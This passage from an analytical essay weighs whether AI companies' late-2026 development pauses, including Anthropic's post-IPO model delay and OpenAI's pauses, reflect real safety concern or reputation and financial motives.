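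In the same essay, Amodei also wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability law, and that obeying an AI law should not shield a company that causes harm. He was answering critics who suspected that the companies were offering audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits. He added that states should remain free to go further than Congress in most areas. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, strongly agreed on liability. Under Amodei's fault standard, a victim would still have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would cost the companies more, but his position is still much less favorable to Anthropic than the immunity its critics expected it to seek.

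Other parts of the plan suit Anthropic well. Amodei still wants export controls that hold back Chinese competitors, and a slower race among American companies would save all of them money. He also called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although at Davos in January he had said he would prefer to stop if every competitor did too. Mowshowitz took the new statement to be about America stopping without China, and asked Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Without an answer, it is unclear whether Amodei opposes any pause or only one that leaves out China.

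The Accord's narrower scope fits the reputation motive better. It binds six companies to checks they design themselves and does not limit the pace of development. Zuckerberg, who saw little need for new restraint, called it "a significant positive step".

### Holding back without a deal

Anthropic's November delay went against its argument in February that one company's restraint was pointless. Its competitors had promised nothing, and OpenAI had released a new flagship two weeks earlier. OpenAI described a similar position in a post on 30 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The company said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

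OpenAI also decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI treats perplexity as the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models and wants the industry to use it to set safety thresholds. Publishing the figure lets competitors see how far ahead or behind they are, which a company interested only in winning would avoid. A joint slowdown would require OpenAI's rivals to publish their figures too. The disclosure also lets OpenAI advertise its progress, so its motives may be mixed here as well.

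Critics had doubted that the companies would do anything alone. In August Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and Gizmodo saw such hedged language as a way to look like champions of safety without taking much initiative. A company gives nothing up by asking for a mechanism that doesn't exist. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the August pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The autumn still fell short of that standard, because each company chose when to stop and when to start again.

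Neither company has yet held back under much pressure to keep going. Anthropic was in the lead when it announced its delay, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, even a selfish leader waits when the danger is high enough. OpenAI replaced its cancelled model within weeks. Both companies kept their most profitable products on sale throughout. No rival clearly overtook either of them because of a pause, so their behavior that autumn is weak evidence of what they would do if one did.

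### The share sale

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. On 2 September, ten days before Amodei's first essay, Nolan had mentioned reports that the company was preparing for the offering. The delay to its next model came 11 days after trading began. The timing gives different reasons to be suspicious of the essay and of the delay.

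Anthropic announced the delay after it had received the money from its offering. A company that wanted its restraint to raise the price would have announced the delay before the sale. A cynic could say that Anthropic expected investors to dislike the delay and kept quiet until they had paid. Amodei might answer that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November, so the delay would have fallen in that month whatever the date of the sale.

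Investors didn't seem to mind. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. Scripps News put the company's valuation at around $1.3 trillion, which would make the rise worth close to $200 billion, far more than six weeks of delay could plausibly cost. Shares move for many reasons, and technology stocks had been unusually volatile all month, so nobody can credit the whole rise to the delay. But if investors do reward restraint on anything like this scale, even a company with no fear of catastrophe would have good reason to show restraint.

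OpenAI's conduct makes the share sale a less complete explanation. Its first pause came in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It too was reportedly preparing to sell shares, but Altman said on the day of Amodei's essay that he would delay the sale. Danger or embarrassment explains OpenAI's timing better than the schedule of a share sale does, because the incident both frightened people and disgraced the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, viewed the August pause favourably in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing means giving a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because it has to. Axios also listed four senior people in ethics and safety who had recently left OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with a company putting safety first.

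The companies were plainly competing over reputation that autumn. Nolan observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look the most attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence. This could be a race to the top or a contest in public relations, depending on whether the companies keep making sacrifices once doing so no longer makes them look better than their rivals.

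Anthropic will have to make such a choice soon. Amodei said that the delay would continue past January if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. Ending the delay in January would prove little, because a sincere company might well be satisfied by then. Extending it would be much stronger evidence of fear of catastrophe, particularly if a competitor had taken the lead and shareholders were asking when the next Claude would arrive.
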